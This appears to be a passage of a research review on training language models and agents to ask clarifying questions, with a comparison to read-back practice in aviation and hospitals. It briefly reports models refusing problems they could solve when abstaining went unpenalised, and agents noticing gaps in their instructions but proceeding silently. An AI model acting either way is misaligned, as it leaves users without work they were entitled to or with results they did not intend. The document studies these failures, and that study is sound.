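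Two other studies had similar results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for declining to answer a solvable problem. With no penalty, the model did best at declining unanswerable problems and identifying what was missing, but it also refused many problems it could have solved.

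These experiments show that rewards control whether a model admits that it can't answer. To ask a clarifying question, the model also has to work out what to ask and use the reply. *Abstain-R1* comes closest to testing this, because its model has to identify the missing information, but no user then supplies it.

Benchmarks are also beginning to take clarifying questions into account. OpenAI's HealthBench gives points for seeking missing context, and a model can't pass HiL-Bench without asking questions. Ta and colleagues, whose test penalizes needless questions, found that models with high accuracy didn't always have a good policy for asking, so an accuracy table can hide differences in how well models ask. The best HiL-Bench scores rose during 2026, as one would expect if models improve at whatever developers measure, although the newer models are also better at most other things.

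### Training with nobody to ask

Agents often learn by attempting tasks in a simulated workplace, where a program checks the finished work. If the simulation includes no user, a question gets no reply and uses up a step. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and a vague instruction leaves the agent with a 30% chance of guessing right. Guessing earns 0.3 on average, and asking first can't earn more. If a simulated user answered and raised the chance of success to 90%, asking would earn 0.9 on average, minus any penalty for interrupting. An agent trained without a user could therefore learn never to ask, even if it noticed every gap in its instructions.

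Song and colleagues' set-up is a documented example of such training, though it used maths problems rather than agents' work. The model received a problem, gave an answer and got a reward of 1 or 0, and asking a question would have scored 0.

Herlihy and colleagues explain why developers might leave users out of training. Realistic conversations are difficult to simulate, and learning directly from live users takes a great many conversations, with a poor experience for those users while the model learns. Their argument is about chatbots, but training with real people is even less practical for agents, whose tasks can last for hours.

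The large developers don't publish full accounts of how they train their agents, so outsiders can't tell how often that training includes a user. Training without a user can't completely explain why models fail to ask, because Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Comparing finished agents doesn't show whether training with a user makes them ask more, because models that ask and models that don't, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder in *Ambig-SWE*, differ in far more than whether they practised with a user. A proper test would train one model twice on the same tasks, once with a simulated user and once without, and compare how often each version asks about complete and incomplete instructions.

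### Missing the gap, or noticing it and carrying on

Some models, such as GPT-4 in Su and Cardie's test, don't ask about a gap because they don't detect it. Others, such as GPT-4.1 in the same test and Claude Opus 4.6 on HiL-Bench, sometimes notice a problem and carry on without asking. In those cases, the failure to ask must have another cause, such as the rewards the model received in training or an instruction to answer directly.

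Experiments with prompts help separate the two because they change the instructions but not the model. When Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask itself whether it had enough information before responding, its behavior changed little. When they told it to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified, it did, often asking more than three questions at once if the request was very vague, and it answered complete requests directly. GPT-4 could therefore write clarifying questions and roughly match them to how much information was missing, but it didn't do so by default.

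*Grounding Gaps* tested a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and to use follow-up questions. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of turns to 42%, well above the 28% for people, and clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%. The prompt made the model ask more often, but its agreement with people on when to ask a clarifying question was slightly worse than chance.

### Speed and users' patience

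Companies sell assistants as a way to save time, and answering an assistant's questions takes time. *User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (2021) warned that asking for clarification in a search engine carries a higher risk of dissatisfying users. The programming harnesses that discourage or block questions suggest that developers worry about interruptions, but they don't show that any company trained a model to ask less because its customers objected.

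User studies suggest that people tolerate questions fairly well. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) asked paid participants to look for a product in an online shop by answering yes-or-no questions. Each participant read a product's description, which then disappeared, and could stop answering at any time. One version of the system corrected participants' mistakes behind the scenes, while the other relied on their answers as given.

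| | Mistakes corrected (53 people) | Answers used as given (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Average time per question | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of questions | 14% | 34% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People tolerated about 80 seconds of questions per product when the questions were productive. They were less patient when their own mistakes misled the system. Some probably continued because they were paid, and about half said they would answer only six to ten questions.

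In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), health professionals queried a medical database through an assistant that could ask for clarification. The assistant asked for it after about a quarter of the questions they had worded themselves. Of 42 such exchanges, 40 were resolved, 36 of them after a single round. The other two came at the end of a session, when the user had stopped replying.

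In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use the same kind of assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and half received the recommendation straight away. People who answered questions were more satisfied, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9, and only 17% of them found answering an extra effort. Part of the increase in satisfaction came from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have a reason to add questions like these.

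The questions also made people less careful. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement in the written brief. People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, while the others spent 81 seconds. They also accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They were most likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited the answer but would arrive a week after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that the assistant has settled that part of the task.

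In all three studies, people were at a screen and expecting to interact. Someone who gives an agent a task and then goes to a meeting may react differently to a question, and may not see it for an hour.

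## Whether training can teach models to ask

If models answer too soon partly because training rewards it, rewarding good questions should make them ask. Researchers have tried this since 2024 with several kinds of reward, mostly on small open models trained with simulated users. The models generally ask better questions after training, but the evidence is weaker that they learn when a question is unnecessary.

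### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Ordinary preference training judges a single reply. Zhang and colleagues instead judge how the conversation ends, in four steps:

1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. Several simulated users, each of whom wants a different answer, reply to each question.
3. A second model answers each user in the light of that reply.
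4. Each candidate scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and preference training moves the model towards the higher-scoring candidates.

Suppose three users ask "How long is a football match?" One means soccer (90 minutes), one American football (60) and one Australian rules (80).

| Candidate | What happens next | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes." | The conversation ends | 1 of 3 |
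| "Do you mean a professional match?" | All say yes, and the model tells each of them 90 | 1 of 3 |
| "Do you mean American football?" | One says yes and hears 60, and the others hear 90 | 2 of 3 |
| "Which kind of football?" | Each user hears the right figure | 3 of 3 |

The method selects the direct answer when there is a tie, so here it selects that over the question about professional matches. It would also select the direct answer if all three users meant soccer, since no question could do better than 3 of 3. The method accounts for the burden of asking only through this tie-break, so it selects a question that helps one more user than the direct answer does, however tiresome the other users find it.

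On factual questions, versions of the three base models that answered without asking clarifying questions scored 21 to 25 out of 100. Versions trained on examples of clarifying questions and then with this method scored 33 to 37.

Part of that gain may come from the simulated users, which knew the correct answer when they wrote their replies, although the researchers discarded any reply that stated it. If a model asks whether the user means a British or an American songwriter, the simulated user can say "British", but a real person who wants to know who wrote a song can't. This may help explain why scores also rose on questions with only one right answer, from about 25 to 38 for Llama 2.

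Another early method, *STaR-GATE* (2024), also learns from how conversations turn out. It has a model practise on simulated users with different backgrounds, then trains the model on the conversations whose questions made the right answer more likely. All three of Zhang and colleagues' models did 0.6 to 5.6 points worse when questions were scored by that likelihood than when they were scored by checking the final answer.

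*Learning to Clarify* (2024) starts from conversations in which each turn is labeled with whether the assistant should ask or answer. If the model makes the wrong choice, its reply becomes a negative example. If it makes the right one, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers, and the whole exchange becomes a positive or negative example depending on the result. Because the labels cover both choices, this method can teach a model when to ask and when not to.

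### A reward for each useful question

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on tasks from HiL-Bench, their test with planted gaps. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, such as 0.75 for three of four.

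Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks five questions and finds three gaps scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. An agent that finds all four gaps by asking 50 questions scores 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 1 = −2.4, and one that never asks scores 0. The reward therefore discourages both silence and indiscriminate questions, but it still encourages speculative ones. A question that finds a new gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a miss subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 15%.

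Trinh and colleagues trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. On tasks of the kind it was trained on, each version asked more relevant questions, found more of the gaps and passed more tasks. The reward didn't depend on passing, so the higher pass rate suggests that the model used the answers it got.

Training on database tasks also improved asking on software tasks, and training on software tasks improved asking on database tasks, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. However, they plot the gains without giving figures, and with 30 test tasks, one task changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points. Every task was missing several pieces of information, so a general habit of asking would help on both kinds. The questions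 became more relevant, which suggests that the model learned more than a habit, but only tasks with nothing missing could show whether it knows when not to ask.

Other training methods reward specific qualities in a question. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives each practice request a list of points that the model should clarify or correct, and reports that training improved the model's questions and made its answers more accurate. Li and colleagues object that writing such a list for every example doesn't scale. *Asking What Matters* rewards a question about a software task for seeking information that affects success and for being one the user can answer. Its 8-billion-parameter question-writing model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

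### Rewards for reducing uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a small model to sit beside an agent and ask questions for it. After each tool call, this "clarifier" reads the result and decides whether to question the user. Its reward is the change in how likely the user's true goal looks to it:

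reward = log P(goal, given the conversation and the user's reply) − log P(goal, given the conversation alone)

If a reply raises the probability of the true goal from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reply distracts the clarifier and the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is about −0.7. Staying silent always earns 0. The actual method also averages over the length of the goal. The simulated user reveals a detail only when asked a specific question, since otherwise the clarifier could earn the reward by asking "Can you tell me more?"

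The test used requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline, but the clarifier had trained only on shop requests. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one. The gain was 5.4 percentage points for the airline and 1.4 for the shop.

Results for Qwen3-8B, one of the five agents, show why the gain was small. It succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when requests were vague and only 18% when it had the user's full intentions, so missing information explained few of its failures. The trained clarifier raised its success rate to 17.8%. When the clarifier was trained on a language model's ratings of question quality instead, the rate fell to 13.2%, lower than with no questions. This supports the suspicion that judging a question on its own is a poor way to tell how useful it will be.

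CIGAsk, a method Li and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a similar reward to teach a model how to ask and a separate bonus to teach it when to ask. To calculate the reward, a frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply. The copy is frozen because the score would otherwise change as the model learns. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions, it asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions.

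The model earns a reward for the accuracy of its final answer, plus a bonus or penalty that depends on whether annotators marked the question as ambiguous. It gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus.

Li and colleagues compared the method against prompting and against partial versions of the training, using 1,952 questions about company finances. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. The answer score measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one.

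| Version | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 31 |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 18 |
| Prompt to choose between asking and answering | 33% | 41% | 48 |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 58 |
| Then rewarded for the final answer only | 9% | 4% | 68 |
| Final answer and information reward | 17% | 4% | 74 |
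| Final answer and ambiguity bonus | 76% | 17% | 74 |
| Full method | 87% | 26% | 80 |

About half of the gain from 58 to 80 came from rewarding accurate final answers, which hardly taught the model to ask. The model could question a simulated user throughout the experiment, but it began to ask often only when training rewarded its choice of whether to ask.

### Disagreement between models as a sign

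CIGAsk needs people to label which practice questions are ambiguous. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) generates these labels automatically by giving each request to five language models and grouping the replies by meaning. If all five replies agree, the request is probably clear. The method measures disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all the replies fall into one group and rises as the groups become more numerous and even. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50, above the threshold of 0.45, so one differing reply is enough to flag a request.

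Models can also disagree because some of them lack the relevant facts, so another model reads the request and judges whether anything is missing. When that judgment conflicts with the entropy, as it did on 52% of the training requests, a further model decides the final label.

For each request that needs clarification, a model writes three questions and a simulated reply to each. Five models that have already answered the request answer it again with each reply, and the question that reduces their disagreement most becomes the training example. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 examples, and the trained model decides by itself whether to ask.

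In one set of requests, 88% needed clarification. Sampling a single model repeatedly flagged only 34%, while sampling five models once each flagged 73%. If a model interprets a request the same way every time, repeated sampling won't reveal the ambiguity, but a different model may interpret it differently.

### Training compared with prompting

Small models respond poorly to instructions about when to ask clarifying questions. In Li and colleagues' test, the model that could choose when to ask asked more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt that made a model reason about ambiguity before choosing whether to ask. It chose correctly 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

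Without special training, larger models do better than smaller ones. In the experiment with customer requests, the Qwen3-8B agent succeeded on 17.8% of tasks with a trained clarifier of 1.7 billion parameters and 18.1% with DeepSeek-V3.1, an untrained model hundreds of times larger. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 asked 3.9 questions per task, compared with 1.3 for the trained clarifier. *SpeakRL* (2025), which rewards a model for both the timing and the content of its questions, reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's but only about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4's.

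Training can therefore give a small model roughly the asking ability of a much larger one, often with fewer questions. That is useful to a company that wants a cheap assistant, but it is little evidence about the strongest models. The largest model trained in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and commercial systems such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex have improved without further training when given stronger instructions and, in one case, an extra tool for asking. A fair comparison would train one copy of a strong model and prompt another, then test both on complete and incomplete requests.

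### What trained models do with clear requests

A model can raise its score on ambiguous requests just by asking more often, so its behaviour on clear ones is the better test of judgment. CIGAsk asks for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones, but clear questions are far more common in the data. Out of 1,000 questions, about 160 would be ambiguous and 840 clear. The model would ask about roughly 140 of the ambiguous ones and 218 of the clear ones, so about three in five of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

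The same training worked much better on another base model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous questions and 3% of clear ones. By the same calculation, only about one in six of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The Qwen and Gemma results each come from a single training run, so part of the difference could be chance.

Li and colleagues also tested the Qwen version on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 6% of one set and 9% of the other, which they present as evidence that it doesn't ask too much. But the second set, NQ Open, consists of real Google searches, and AmbigQA's annotators found 56% of those they checked to be ambiguous, so the model may have failed to ask about most of the ambiguous questions in that set.

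The Llama 2 model that Zhang and colleagues trained to choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on 56% of the test questions. Its choices matched the annotators' labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random while asking equally often. About 60% of the questions were ambiguous, so always asking would have matched the labels more often. The model was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices. It seems to have learned more about which questions it could answer than about which were ambiguous.

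The results for CLAIM depend heavily on the mix of requests in each test.

| Test set | Requests that needed a question | Accuracy of always asking | Llama 3.1 8B before training | After CLAIM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAMBER | 50% | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 62% | 61% | 82% |
| IN3 | 88% | 88% | 79% | 87% |

On IN3, a model that always asked would have been slightly more accurate than the trained model. CLAMBER is the fairest of the three tests, because a model that always asks or never asks can't score above 50%. Training raised accuracy on it by 10 points, but the model still made the wrong choice about a third of the time.

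The HiL-Bench training experiment included no complete requests, and neither did the main tests of the clarifier for shop and airline customers. The clarifier's reward discouraged questions that would add nothing, and it went from asking 4.2 questions per task before training to 1.3 afterwards. The drop is a good sign, but it doesn't show how often the clarifier would interrupt someone whose request was already complete.

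### Learning when to stop

A model that learns to ask one clarifying question may still not ask a second or third when they are needed. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to identify what a speaker was referring to, in dialogues that needed up to three questions. Models that learned from examples asked the right number of questions in 89% of the dialogues that needed two and 67% of those that needed three. For models trained with one reinforcement learning method, the figures were 65% and 34%. With another such method, one training run produced a model that stopped after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that needed two or three. Rewarding the outcome can therefore produce a model that does well on average but poorly on the hardest cases.

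Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested how a model chooses questions and decides when to stop asking in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for a picture. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and wrote its own description. The reward was the share of the hidden details the model recovered.

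When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6%, about the same as the untrained model's 14.8%, so nearly all the gain came from asking rather than from better guesses. One drawback was that the trained model's questions were at least 20 words longer on average.

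When the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less. They had practised only with a fixed number of questions, so training had never rewarded them for deciding to continue. Practice with an impatient simulated user, who could stop answering at any time, didn't clearly help with impatient users later. The version trained with a patient user recovered slightly more, 69% compared with 66%.

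### From simulated users to real people

Simulated users usually know what they want and answer every question. To test how much the quality of those answers matters, Li and colleagues repeated the CIGAsk training with two small models in place of GPT-4o as the simulated user. With a simulator of 7 billion parameters, the results hardly changed. With one of 3 billion parameters, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%. In a check of eight conversations, this simulator's reply fitted its assigned meaning in only one. In another, when asked which period it meant, it said "Fiscal Year 2019" when it was supposed to mean the change from the first quarter to the second.

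Real people also make mistakes, as participants did in Zou and colleagues' online-shop study. Training only with accurate users does not teach a model to check doubtful replies.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of agents. For the study, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carried out tasks from τ-Bench, which also supplied the simulated shop and airline customers for the clarifier experiment. Results from τ-Bench may therefore not carry over to real customers, especially those whose English differs from the simulator's.

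Whether training helps at all can depend on the choice of user simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people chose familiar writing tasks and compared two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. An assistant trained with a language model role-playing a user did about as well as the untrained assistant, while one trained with a simulator fine-tuned to act as a user beat both. Participants compared the assistants' help as a whole, not only their questions.

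Pranav M R and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on simulated users can help real users. In a preregistered study, 76 people each looked at six photographs, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered an assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The trained and untrained models each handled half of the rounds. With the trained model, people got pictures closer to the photographs while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This shows that the model had learned what to ask, but the study didn't test whether it could learn when to ask, because the assistant asked a question on every turn until the person stopped it.

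### Whether better asking reduces harm

None of these experiments measured harm outside a test. They counted correct answers, completed tasks and recovered details, and mistakes led to nothing worse than a poor image or a failed exercise. An agent that finds more gaps in its instructions will probably make fewer wrong purchases, but nobody has compared trained and untrained versions of an agent in ordinary use and counted the unwanted orders or lost files.

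Better asking could also make people more likely to accept an assistant's recommendations, including flawed ones. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people who had answered questions accepted more of the flawed recommendations than people who hadn't been asked anything, but also more of the correct ones (76% compared with 61%). Whether this helps therefore depends on how often the assistant is right.

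The rewards also do not vary with the stakes. Considered alone, CIGAsk's bonus makes asking worthwhile when the chance that a question is ambiguous exceeds one in three. For HiL-Bench's reward, the threshold is a 15% chance of hitting a gap. A model that followed either rule would apply the same threshold to naming a temporary file as to deleting a customer's records.

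## Read-back in aviation and medicine

Unlike a clarifying question, a read-back can expose a mistake that the receiver doesn't suspect. Pilots have read instructions back for decades, and US hospitals have adopted the practice. Studies in both fields have counted how often read-backs expose mistakes and how often senders miss them.

### How controllers and pilots use it

Air traffic controllers give pilots clearances, which are permissions or instructions to turn, change altitude, take off and so on. In an example from *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a controller tells Air France 213 to turn right to heading 270 (due west). The pilot answers "turn right heading two seven zero air france two one three". The controller compares this with the instruction and says nothing more if they match. If the pilot had answered "two five zero", the controller would have repeated the correct heading.

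The pilot's answer ends with the call sign, the name that identifies the aircraft on the radio. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) explains that US rules require controllers to check the call sign as well as the content, because the wrong aircraft may have accepted the instruction.

Researchers call a pilot's incorrect repetition of an instruction a read-back error, and a controller's failure to correct it a hear-back error. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) gives an example of both. A controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot replied, "Ok, three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", and the controller missed the error. An aircraft that followed that read-back would have flown 100 degrees off its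 assigned heading.

In the 48 hours of recordings in that study, pilots made 127 requests for controllers to repeat something and 81 incorrect read-backs. Pilots made the requests when they had doubts, but the read-backs also exposed mistakes that many of them presumably didn't suspect, though some may have had doubts and kept quiet. Cardosi and colleagues warn that some pilots repeat what they think they heard and hope the controller will catch any error, and want pilots to ask instead.

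### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 people, according to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*. Both had diverted there after a bombing at their destination airport. Low cloud hid the aircraft from the control tower and from each other. A KLM aircraft had turned around at the end of the runway to take off, while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing towards it on the same runway.

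The KLM crew told the tower that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their clearance. The tower replied with the route to fly after take-off, which was not permission to take off. The co-pilot read the route back and added, "we are now at take-off". The Museum of Flight's *The World's Worst Aircraft Disaster* explains that this could describe either a position or an action. The controller thought the aircraft was waiting at the take-off point, but it had already started to move.

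The controller answered "O.K." and then told the KLM crew to stand by for take-off. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard a whistling sound for about three seconds.

The Spanish Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) concluded that the fundamental cause was the KLM captain's decision to take off without clearance. When the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft had left the runway, the captain emphatically said it had. The report lists inadequate language as a contributing factor. It calls the controller's "O.K." incorrect but irrelevant, because the take-off had begun about six and a half seconds earlier.

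The report criticises the words the co-pilot added, not his repetition of the route. A correct read-back confirms only the details it repeats, and the fatal misunderstanding was about whether the aircraft was cleared to take off. The added words were a sign of that misunderstanding. If the controller had asked whether the aircraft was moving, he might have been able to order it to stop, though the answer may have come too late.

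Someone using an AI agent could face the same ambiguity. "I'm at checkout" could mean that the agent has reached the payment page or that it is paying. The agent could avoid this by saying "I haven't paid yet."

### How often controllers miss a wrong read-back

Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, led or co-wrote several studies of ordinary radio traffic for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In each, analysts listened to recordings and compared what controllers said with what pilots repeated.

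*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered the centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered airport towers. The 1996 study covered approach control, which guides aircraft in the busy airspace around airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) reported a smaller count, based on recordings from June 2016.

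| Study | Setting | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Missed by controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, 1993 | Between airports | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi, 1994 | Towers | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, 1996 | Approach control | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, 2017 | Between airports | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Altogether, pilots made read-back errors after 0.6% of instructions, and controllers missed about a third of those errors, leaving an uncorrected error in about one instruction in 500. The separate percentages are unstable because they are based on so few errors. The true number of misunderstandings is probably higher, since a pilot who doesn't repeat a detail can't reveal a mistake about it. In approach control, pilots repeated the whole message only 60% of the time.

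Pilots generally made more read-back errors when messages were longer. In approach control, they made errors in 0.7% of read-backs of messages with one piece of information and 3.6% of those with five. The rate fell for the longest messages, perhaps because many were routine landing instructions that pilots expected.

Controllers missed 3 of 14 wrong altitudes but 16 of 29 wrong headings. In another 79 cases, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and controllers left 53% of these mismatches uncorrected. Between airports, controllers missed only 11% of the errors in content but left 61% of the call sign mismatches uncorrected. An agent's user may likewise check what an order contains more carefully than where it is going.

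Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, found much worse figures in 50 hours of recordings from five of the busiest US approach centres. About 6% of read-backs contained an error, and controllers left 665 of 723 errors uncorrected. Much of the difference comes from stricter scoring. Almost two thirds of the errors were omissions, such as "eighty knots" for 180 knots, which a controller can reasonably let pass because airliners don't fly that slowly. Under looser scoring, the error rate fell to 1.3%.

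Strict scoring doesn't explain all the errors. In 128 cases, the pilot read back a different number, and controllers corrected only 38 of them. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) found wrong or swapped details in 4.0% of pilots' responses during flight between airports, and recommended that controllers include no more than three topics, such as altitude or speed, in a message.

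These studies can't show how many accidents read-back prevents, because they include no comparable flights without it. They also rarely show what happened after a missed error, since each recording covers one controller's position for an hour. Chen and colleagues estimate that missed errors contributed to 129 runway incursions (unauthorised aircraft on a runway) in the US over six years, or one for every 163,000 missed errors. This estimate is rough because it assumes one wrong read-back an hour on each tower frequency, day and night.

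Most read-back errors that controllers miss are harmless. The pilot may have understood the instruction and simply misspoken. If the pilot did misunderstand, the controller may see on a display that the aircraft has left its assigned course or altitude, as SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024) notes. An AI agent's user often has no such chance to catch a mistaken order before the parcel arrives.

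### Read-back in hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, included read-back in its patient safety goals for 2004, according to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO’s read-back requirement*. Dartmouth Medicine describes the rule as covering spoken orders and critical laboratory results, whether in person or by telephone. UR Medicine Labs' procedure for callers asking for results, announced in *Verbal Results Read-back Verification* (2014), also required each caller to identify the patient in two ways, such as by full name and date of birth. This guards against giving out the wrong patient's result.

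Staff also use read-backs face to face. In one of AHRQ's examples, a team member calls out that a patient's blood pressure has fallen from 90/60 to 80/48. A colleague repeats the numbers, and the first person confirms them by saying "Correct". On the aviation tapes, by contrast, analysts treated a controller's silence as acceptance, although silence can also mean that the sender didn't hear the read-back.

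Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-back at three healthcare organisations. Laboratory staff who telephoned critical results asked the recipients to repeat them. The staff detected and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls.

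The 822 read-backs took an average of 12.8 seconds each, or just under three hours in total. That is about six minutes for each error corrected, which is a small burden if even a few of those errors would have led to the wrong treatment.

The study had no comparison group, but it can show that read-back exposed these errors, because each recipient had just repeated something wrong. It can't show how many patients read-back protected, since someone might have noticed an error later, or the error might not have affected treatment. Errors that both people missed also went uncounted.

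Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014), in *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, report better transfer of information with read-back. In a simulation, researchers can know exactly what each person was told and check what they remember. A simulation can show that read-back causes the improvement if researchers decide which messages staff repeat. If staff decide for themselves, they may repeat the messages they were already paying attention to.

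Read-back can't recover information that nobody mentions. In *Errors in after-hours phone consultations*, Joffe, Turley and colleagues had 22 nurses phone physicians about six simulated cases. The nurses mentioned the patient's immediate problem, such as confusion, in 90% of calls, but relevant background in only 33%. When a nurse left out the background, the physician asked a question likely to reveal it only 12% of the time. Even a perfect read-back of the physician's order would not have supplied the missing background.

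In I-PASS, a method for handing over patients between clinicians, the receiver briefly restates what they heard and then has a chance to ask questions. The method also changes what the outgoing clinician has to cover, including what to do if the patient's condition changes, so a fall in errors after a hospital adopts it can't be credited to the read-back alone.

### Software that checks read-backs

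Engineers have built software that compares a controller's instruction with the pilot's answer and raises an alert if they differ. A word-for-word comparison won't work, because pilots often shorten or reorder what they heard. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, give the example of "speed bird two zero zero zero", which a pilot may repeat as "speed bird two thousand". Their software turns speech into text and extracts the commands before comparing them.

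On real recordings from Icelandic airspace, the software detected 81% of wrong read-backs. In trials with six controllers, who produced deliberately difficult errors, it detected 80%, and 11% of its alerts were false. The share of false alerts could be much higher in normal traffic, where errors are rare. For example, if 1 read-back in 100 is wrong, and the software flags 80% of wrong read-backs and 1% of correct ones, it would raise 80 correct alerts and 99 false ones in 10,000 read-backs.

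Language models can also compare a read-back with the original instruction. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a pilot who was told to turn to heading 330 but read back "30" and gave his flight number as 1118 instead of 118. The system's language model recognised the read-back as wrong, but a plug-in accepted it. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, a model judges both whether there is an error and how risky it is. A pilot's "ehm" is harmless, for example, but leaving out the assigned heading means the controller can't verify where the aircraft will go.

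These systems check someone else's read-back, as a controller does. An assistant that reads a user's order back has the pilot's role, and how well the read-back works depends on what the user notices. Their results are still useful, because a second program could check an agent's read-back before the user sees it.

### Reading back a grocery order

Suppose a user types, "Order a chicken, 2 kg of potatoes and a lemon tart for Sunday lunch, delivered to Mum." The agent puts two 2 kg bags of potatoes in the cart, chooses a frozen chicken, and uses a saved address that the user's mother moved out of in the spring. It doesn't suspect that any of these is a mistake, so it doesn't ask about them.

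It could read the order back in two ways:

- from the user's message: "Ordering a chicken, 2 kg of potatoes and a lemon tart for Mum on Sunday."
- from the shopping cart: "To 14 Elm Road, Sunday 10 to 11 a.m.: 1 frozen chicken, 4 kg of potatoes, 1 lemon tart. £21 including delivery."

As in the duplicates folder example, the user will approve a read-back that only repeats their own words. The read-back from the cart shows the old address, the extra potatoes and a chicken that won't thaw in time for lunch, so the user can correct all three in one reply.

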